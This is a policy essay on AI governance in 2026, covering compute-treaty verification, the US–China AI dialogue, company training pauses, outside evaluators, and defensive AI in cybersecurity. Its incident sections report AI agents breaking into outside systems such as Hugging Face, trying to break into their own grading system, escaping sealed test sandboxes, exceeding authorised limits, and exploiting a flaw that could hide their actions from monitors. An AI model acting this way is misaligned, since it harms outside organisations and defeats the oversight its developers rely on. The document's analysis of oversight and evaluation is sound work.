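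The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. The difference depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the economy. If the uses are hard to distinguish, inspectors have to inspect closely. If the technology is also deeply embedded, doing so exposes many unrelated secrets. Arms control is hardest when both are true, because any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating reveals more than the host can accept.

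AI in general fits that description almost perfectly. The same model can plan deliveries for a shop or an army, and companies and armed forces both want to use AI throughout their operations. But a treaty could limit computing power rather than how AI is used. Large clusters of specialised chips are much easier to recognise than dangerous software, so this kind of limit needs less intrusive inspection, though it also restricts harmless work on the same chips.

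Limiting inspections to a narrower question also helps protect secrets. The neutron detector was used to tell one missile from another, and a flexHEG would report only whether a training run had kept to the rule. Another approach is to let inspectors analyse records inside the host's building, on computers that both sides trust, and take away only the result. Both approaches protect trade secrets better than the locations of chips, which inspectors still have to know.

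*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report by Ben Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examines several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the technology and about trust between states. It concludes that states could eventually verify some agreements about large-scale AI, but only after a good deal of research and engineering. That is encouraging for a treaty some years away but less helpful to a government that thinks it has to decide now.

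### If smaller computers can do the same work

Better algorithms could undermine any limit on chips. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes a year to train on 8,000 chips today could be trained in a year on about 350 of the same chips three years from now, few enough for a government to hide in an ordinary office building.

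One reply is that better algorithms help large data centres as well as small ones, so the most powerful models will still come from the places with the most chips. Aarne and Petrie rely on something like this when they say that small amounts of unregistered computing power probably wouldn't prevent their system from governing the most powerful models. The reply is good if the treaty lets large developers keep advancing under safety rules, but much weaker under a moratorium. The largest data centres would stop developing more powerful models while hidden ones got more out of their chips, and if danger begins at some fixed level of capability, smaller and smaller computers would be able to reach it.

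Governments could keep lowering the limit, and Aarne and Petrie expect that they will have to renegotiate their thresholds. But each reduction would bring more ordinary computers under inspection and would need the consent of states that might have come to like the old limit.

A cap on chips might also slow progress in algorithms, because researchers find better methods largely by running experiments, which need chips. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, but it could greatly change how long a treaty's safety margin lasts. Suppose a treaty caps computing power at a hundredth of the level thought dangerous. If better algorithms halve every eight months the computing power needed for the same capability, the margin lasts about four and a half years. It lasts nearly nine if the cap halves the pace of that progress.

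MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025 would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations and moves any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a monitored site. An H100 working at 40% of its rated speed does about 1.25 × 10²² operations a year, so a cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the training limit. The draft also forbids research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

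The limits on chips look checkable, but the ban on research looks much harder to verify, because a few people can have a good idea without any special equipment. Inspectors would have to depend on interviews, whistleblowers and spies, and governments would have to decide which mathematics was forbidden. MIRI also concedes that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, published its own path to a slowdown, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. On any such path, governments must either let the race continue until hardware can prove what it computed or rely on cruder checks at first. A register of chips is the obvious place to start. It needs no new technology, and recording a chip as it leaves the factory is easier than finding it five years later. A government could support a register even if it hadn't decided whether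 it would ever want to pause.

### A channel for accidents

The United States and China have been discussing whether to warn each other about AI accidents. This is much more modest than an arms limit, because it wouldn't restrict what either side builds. The American and Soviet governments made similar agreements when they set up a hotline in 1963 and, in 1972, adopted rules to prevent incidents at sea. Those agreements were meant to make it less likely that a misunderstanding would start a war, and they didn't require either side to give up any warheads.

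AI could easily lead a state to mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had broken into a Chinese bank instead. Officials in Beijing would have wanted to know quickly whether it was an accident or an American attack, and a call from Washington would have helped even if they only half believed it.

He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, have held a first session of talks on AI. They met during trade negotiations in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September 2026, and agreed on a channel for AI-related incidents and a second session by the end of November, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's account in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Days later, Trump and Xi endorsed the channel and the second session at their summit in Washington.

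The two governments presented this differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the leaders had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Chinese officials kept saying "artificial intelligence". When a journalist asked whether the dialogue would be enough to govern AI worldwide, the foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, welcomed it but said the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

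Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a research institute with close ties to the Chinese state, has proposed that China and the United States develop a shared vocabulary of AI risks. Without one, the two countries could disagree about what counts as an "incident". An American official might report a serious loss of control, while a Chinese official might file the same event as a software fault.

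A shared vocabulary wouldn't make a government tell its rivals about an accident. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, the Soviet government said nothing in public for two days, until Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. A government that lost control of an AI system would want to avoid the same embarrassment, and would also be reluctant to reveal how capable the system was.

Trump has shown little interest in going beyond warnings. After the September summit, he ruled out combining American and Chinese efforts and said of American AI, "I'm not looking to open it up," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That attitude is compatible with an incident channel, where each side decides what to tell the other, but not with inspection of data centres.

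### What November produced

Bessent described a slightly larger agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against overestimating how far their interests would coincide. Exchanging test methods would not limit either country, but the two governments would find it much easier to write a limit later if they measured capabilities in the same way.

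Neither government was very conciliatory before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. The same day, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about a declaration on AI that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, objected to drawing ideological lines and forming closed, exclusive groups, as reported in Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026).

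In Shenzhen, Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). According to the Chinese account, there would also be an action plan for the whole relationship and more cooperation on AI. But The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough, and the White House was slow to publish its own account.

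The most specific result came on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI shouldn't authorise major operations by itself. This is broader than the understanding Xi reached with Joe Biden in November 2024, which covered only the use of nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that neither government put the new agreement in a written statement. The Chinese account mentions human control of AI in general but no particular limit on weapons.

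It isn't clear what the rule would require. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation in advance or would have to confirm each strike. Even confirming each strike might mean little if the commander had ten seconds to accept a machine's recommendation. Neither government has said how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. So far the agreement is a statement of intent on the subject that inspectors would find hardest to check. American generals who object to taking people out of the decision can at least cite Bessent's account, but Chinese generals have only Xi's general remark about human control.

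The US and China confirmed that the second session of their AI dialogue would be held on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, but its results were still unclear in early December. The dialogue is part of the trade talks, which could be a weakness because the trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* quotes analysts who expect China to respond to further chip restrictions with similar measures. Trump may also find it harder to deliver what he promises, since the Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November.

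Some Chinese experts who reject a general slowdown would accept narrower rules. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, Gao Wen said that restrictions should apply to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI with civil aviation, where safety standards and compulsory incident reporting haven't stopped progress, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. But rival states may be less willing than airlines to report incidents, because a foreign military could learn from the reports.

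Gilad Abiri suggested a similar next step in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published three days before the November session. He wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Each government could impose these duties on its own companies without admitting foreign inspectors. The companies would be more likely to accept the duties if they knew their competitors had the same ones.

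## Can competing companies slow down together?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. The policy had committed the company to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready, but in February 2026 Anthropic changed it so that the company no longer had to pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The argument for the change is that AI moves quickly, so a rigid promise can tie a company to measures that are no longer useful. Against this, it can be argued that a company that decides each time whether to pause can usually find a reason to carry on.

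Seven months later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the whole industry to slow down. By December, Anthropic and OpenAI had each halted or delayed some training twice, but neither had persuaded a competitor to stop at the same time.

### What a company loses by slowing down alone

The most obvious loss for a company that slows down is revenue. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November, it warned in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. Amodei has also said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

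A company that falls behind may lose researchers who want to work on the most advanced models. But it can also lose researchers by going too fast, as Anthropic did in September when Jacob Coxon resigned with a public warning about the technology. Amodei thinks caution helps with recruitment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the idea, but worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may name a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic.

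Amodei's main argument for staying in front is that it gives Anthropic more influence over other companies. He wants them to copy its safety practices in a "race to the top". He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field, and that Anthropic can have some of this influence from behind. Mowshowitz points out that this weakens the case for racing to be first.

Companies also can't be sure what their competitors are doing. In June, Anthropic argued that one company pausing alone would only change who led the field (Quartz, 2026). Companies can hide training runs far more easily than governments can hide missile silos, and Anthropic called the incentive to "defect quietly" enormous. If that is right, companies are closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a trust dilemma, and inspections alone wouldn't slow them down.

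Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down. Rivals who agree to delay their products may be forming an illegal cartel, even if their motives are good. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would endanger the public. Sharing test methods carries less legal risk than agreeing on how long to wait before training a model. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. In a blog post about its summer incidents, Anthropic asked for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

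### The incidents and the pauses

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. They attacked targets nobody had assigned and tried to get into the system grading them. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. He fears that within six to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaves no better could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That is his estimate, but the incident shows that a developer can lose control of many agents at once.

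Anthropic had similar trouble. Its Claude models reached the internet from test environments it had meant to seal off, then entered outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic disclosed three affected organisations at the end of July. In September, one of OpenAI's research models gained limited internet access. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The problem was clearly wider than the attack on Hugging Face, though these cases were not necessarily all break-ins.

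The two companies paused or delayed work four times between the summer and December.

| Company | When | What it stopped | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks in the summer | Some training of its latest models | The Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic | Several weeks in the summer | Some training of unreleased models | Its own July disclosures |
| OpenAI | 11 days, to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | A model's access to the internet |
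| Anthropic | November to at least January | The start of training for its next model | Stronger safeguards, with no new incident |

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August and moved resources to safety. The pause covered training to prepare models for release, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed a pause about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic also moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios reports that each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job.

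During the September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. They found unknown software flaws, escaped their restricted environments and reached the live internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October. OpenAI gave this account on 23 October, about three weeks later, so a competitor that wanted to pause for exactly as long would have had trouble knowing when to resume.

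OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. Cancelling a release costs a company sales, but it can still use the model in its own research, where self-improving AI would begin.

Three of the four pauses followed a company's own incidents. The exception is Anthropic's delay to pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed it by at least six weeks to meet a higher safety standard, and would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Staff had meanwhile fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on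 AI*.

Even this pause was partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) explains that Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time. Anthropic also released two models on 9 November, although it was holding back the general release of some newer ones. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date for pretraining or will see the day it starts. But the prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a company that lies in a prospectus risks legal trouble. The blog therefore accepts that Anthropic did postpone something.

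The delay doesn't seem to have hurt the company's share price, which rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. But funds that track a major index had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution.

### An appeal to the whole industry

Employees of AI companies made their own appeal in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Amodei's September essay links to. Amodei had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling powerful models from the weak ones available then. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the attack on Hugging Face. He wrote that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well.

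His plan had three steps:

1. Each leading company would give outside evaluators roughly the access that an employee has, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

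Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support. They didn't all support the same thing. Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Musk thought research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't stop a company from using each model to build the next. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and cited Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

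An AI company's mistakes can harm outsiders, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A careful company can't protect outsiders from a careless rival by delaying its own model. Zuckerberg's position would be reasonable if each company's mistakes harmed only itself.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is pushing companies towards recklessness, but objects to letting them police themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A slower race could help the leading company stay ahead. That doesn't make Amodei's warning false, but it is a good reason for someone else to set the limits.

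On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They pledged to strengthen internal controls and work with independent auditors or evaluators. Meta could sign without changing its position on a slowdown, because the accord is voluntary and concerns oversight rather than the speed of development. President Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing", according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

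Agreeing on speed itself proved harder. In October, Altman told OpenAI's employees about three proposals the industry had discussed, but The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* doubted that all the leading developers would agree on one.

### Letting the evaluators in

Outside evaluators could solve part of the trust problem. If they worked inside every leading company, they could confirm that a training run had stopped, and competitors might believe them.

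Anthropic has partly kept its promise. On 15 October it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving access to METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI. Six METR employees get access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, though they can't see users' data, legal material or details of how the models are built. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that METR can publish its conclusions, but Anthropic may ask it to redact information in agreed categories. Using this access, METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, which outsiders could not have measured themselves.

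Accenture, a consulting firm, is a more awkward choice. Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially. Accenture may not depend on Anthropic, but it has a business reason to avoid embarrassing it. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that nobody should evaluate a company with which they do other significant business.

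OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but says that their access falls short of what Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. The company calls this a first phase, so it may still fully keep his promise.

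There was also a dispute over how freely employees could talk to evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, CNBC reports. Whoever is right, the dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking to evaluators, who need them to point out where to look.

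Evaluators can also find a problem without being able to ensure that the company fixes it. The safety groups METR and Redwood Research found a weakness that could have let OpenAI's agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times.

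### Binding everyone

A law can bind a company that does not want to slow down. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission has much less power over a model that an American company trains in California and uses only in its own research.

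American states have acted before Congress. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 53 also address frontier developers. Requirements like these give the public more information about what companies do, but they don't make competitors pause together. A company can also treat them as paperwork. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept a separate policy for its real decisions.

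On 30 November Amodei proposed a federal law that would go further. Companies would have to assess risks before training a model and again before releasing it, submit to tests and audits, and let evaluators in. Public agencies or licensed testers could block training or release. A company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause.

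Anthropic said it would start by observing a 14-day wait of its own. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds this hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that, once AI starts to improve itself, it might need six more generations to reach the level he fears. Six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, roughly the extra time Amodei asked for in September.

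Even these figures overstate the slowdown, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. If AI doubles the speed of research, as METR's finding suggests, Anthropic would lose only about a week of progress by going without any AI for 14 days. The loss would grow as AI took over more of the work. Anthropic also exempts safety and security research, and what its researchers learn there may help them build more capable models too.

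OpenAI published a different plan a few hours later. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI said its September pause had come at "a real competitive cost" and it often made safety decisions without knowing whether others followed comparable standards.

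OpenAI would base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word of a text. A model that consistently gives the correct word a probability of 1 in 10 has a perplexity of 10, and improving to 1 in 5 lowers its perplexity to 5. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that companies' figures are hard to compare and that perplexity doesn't reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models considerably more capable.

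Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* says OpenAI's and Amodei's plans differ mainly in who decides. OpenAI relies on agreement among the companies and doesn't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei would write the rules into law. His approach deals better with a company like Meta, which could decline to join an agreement. It also deals better with competition law, since Congress can require a delay that companies might not be allowed to arrange among themselves. But Congress would have to pass the bill, and Trump, who prefers to let the companies police themselves, could veto it.

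## Is defensive AI needed against hostile AI, and would it work?

Some developers will ignore any law or agreement on AI, and thieves could steal a dangerous model from a developer who obeys. One response is defensive AI, which protects people and systems against hostile humans or hostile AI. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, made an early case for it in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023). He supports strict regulation but thinks humanity also needs a "Plan B".

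### Bengio's argument

His reasoning has four steps:

1. Regulation won't stop every dangerous system. Some countries will have weak rules, some companies and armies will cut corners to keep up with rivals, and terrorists will ignore the rules.
2. A single AI with harmful goals could do enormous damage, whether a person gave it those goals or it developed them itself. When the damage could include human extinction, even a tiny probability is too high.
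3. Human defenders might not be able to keep up. Bengio imagines millions of computer viruses whose attacks are coordinated in ways no human team could devise.
4. Trusted institutions therefore need defensive AI that is more intelligent than the hostile kind, or at least as capable.

He would give this work to several non-profit laboratories in democratic countries, which would keep their methods secret from attackers.

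Events in 2026 support the first step. OpenAI and Anthropic both had detailed safety policies, but both lost control of agents that then got into other organisations' systems. The second step has less support, because those incidents did little damage and the fear of catastrophe still depends on forecasts about more capable systems.

The claim that even a tiny probability is too high also counts against Bengio's own proposal. He admits that nobody knows how to build an AI that is guaranteed to be safe, so a defensive AI might escape control. That risk has to be compared with the risk from hostile AI. Suppose hostile AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, and defensive AI would prevent half of such catastrophes. Building defensive AI then makes sense only if its own chance of causing one is less than about 2.5%.

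The third step is right about finding software flaws, which AI now does much faster than people. The evidence for the fourth step is mixed, because the main shortage in 2026 was of people to check and fix the flaws AI had found.

### Why scale matters

The offence–defence balance is how much easier or cheaper it is to attack successfully than to defend. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, show that this balance can shift when both sides increase their spending by the same proportion. Strategists often treat it as a fixed ratio, so that if $3 million spent on attack just overcomes $1 million spent on defence, $6 million should just overcome $2 million. But a wall along half a border is nearly useless, because an invader can go round it. If both countries double their spending, the wall covers the whole border and the defender is much better off.

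They apply the same idea to zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. An attacker finds each with probability p, and a defender independently finds and fixes each with the same probability. The attacker can use a flaw only if he finds it and the defender misses it, which has probability p(1 − p), so the expected number of usable flaws is 100p(1 − p). That is 9 when p is 0.1, 25 when p is 0.5, 9 when p is 0.9, and about 1 when p is 0.99.

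When attackers and defenders each find only a few of the flaws in software, they mostly find different ones, so better tools help the attacker. Once each finds more than half, the defender leaves so few unfixed that further improvement helps the defender. On this model, AI could make software less secure for some years and then much more secure.

An average of one usable flaw is still not very safe. In this example, when p is 0.99, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and p would have to reach about 0.9995 to bring that chance below 5%. But one flaw rarely opens a whole network. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists advantages on both sides. An attacker chooses when and where to strike and needs to succeed only once, but also needs time and may have to get through several layers of protection.

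The model assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If they use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this would help the defender. The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. In reality, programmers add them all the time, so defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones appear.

More effort on both sides doesn't always help defence. If a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, and each has a 70% chance of hitting, an average of 0.9 out of 10 missiles get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, an average of 9 out of 100 get through. A defender can't fill the sky with interceptors, whereas a programmer can in principle fix every flaw in a piece of software. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defence against drone swarms may fall between these two cases, because defending drones can hover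 near a target and attack several intruders in turn.

### When finding is faster than fixing

In the software model, a defender who finds a flaw fixes it at once. Real repairs take longer. Someone has to confirm that the flaw exists, write a patch and test it, and then every user has to install it. Suppose the defender manages to do all this in time for only a fraction f of the flaws it finds. The expected number of usable flaws becomes 100p(1 − fp), which gives these results:

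| Share of found flaws fixed in time | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 25 | 9 | 1 |
| 90% | 9 | 28 | 17 | 11 |
| 50% | 10 | 38 | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 10 | 48 | 82 | 89 |

The number of usable flaws peaks when p equals 1/(2f). If the defender fixes in time no more than half of the flaws it finds, p never exceeds that value, and every improvement in search tools helps the attacker. Giving defenders a more powerful AI could then make little difference unless it also speeds up repairs.

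A patch can help attackers. They can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, then attack anyone who hasn't updated, so the organisations slowest to update are in the most danger. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) warns that AI could produce far more attacks by replacing the skilled people who now carry them out. A small hospital with old computers, for example, may have been safe mainly because no skilled hacker had time to attack it.

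*Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that defenders could gain more from AI than attackers because they can put delays and obstacles in an intruder's way. CSET considers this advantage far from guaranteed. It depends on AI reliably doing work that now overwhelms security staff, and on defenders keeping up with new methods of attack.

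Biological defence is harder because it needs physical production. In January 2020, Moderna designed its covid vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome, but American regulators didn't authorise the vaccine until December. An AI that designed it in an hour would have saved only a few days, because most of the time went on trials and manufacturing. Meanwhile, if infections double every five days and nothing slows them, one case becomes a million in a hundred days.

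AI can't turn an idea for a disease into an epidemic by itself, because an attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill. But once an infection is spreading, it makes its own copies, while factories have to make every mask and dose. The most useful biological defences may therefore be those that governments can put in place before they know what the disease will be, such as air filters and checks on orders of synthetic DNA.

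### What the new models can do

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs two cyber ranges, which are simulated multi-step attacks. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both from start to finish, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). This is good evidence that a model can link the steps of an attack, but weaker evidence that it would succeed against a real network, whose staff might notice the intruder and shut it out.

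OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. But the model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from more recent ones. It used 20 serious flaws that researchers disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra gained the ability to run its own code much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did, and that during the test it also found two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI ran this test itself, but it could prove the last claim simply by having V8's maintainers check the two flaws.

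### What defenders have fixed

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. In June the company added about 150 organisations, including power, water and healthcare providers (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

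Mozilla is the clearest example of success. It found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Mozilla owns the code, employs the programmers and can send the update to its users.

Repairs have gone much more slowly in open-source software, which anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. One flaw that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices. It would have let an attacker create a convincing copy of a bank's website. The wolfSSL project has fixed it, but most of the flaws Anthropic has reported are still open. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November on its public dashboard:

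| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, so that share should rise. Some reports may be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without an outside check. A patch only protects people who install it, and the dashboard doesn't track how many people have.

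Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about software flaws, gets a lower figure. His *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026) counts only 217 fixes in the ledger where Anthropic lists individual findings. In September, his *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found 202 fixes in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard. Over the next two months, the ledger gained 15 fixes and the dashboard about 208. Even at the dashboard's rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the flaws already reported, if all of those are real.

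Garrity also seems to misread the ledger's duplicates, of which there are about 1,650, as a sign that Anthropic withholds findings until somebody else discovers them. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the label means that Claude had found the same flaw twice. A flaw that other people already knew about would normally count as withdrawn, and only 419 entries are withdrawn, some for other reasons. The repeated finds could even be mildly good news, since they suggest that similar tools tend to find the same flaws, which is the case in which Garfinkel and Dafoe's model favours defence.

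His claim about quality is better supported. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports. According to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), 19 of the 34 that Stenberg had assessed by early November weren't vulnerabilities, and six were minor. Curl is only one project, but every false report takes up time that a volunteer could have spent on a real one. In May, several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

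The security expert Bruce Schneier objected in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of flaws that attackers could still use. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, attackers may already have much of the ability that Glasswing was supposed to give defenders first.

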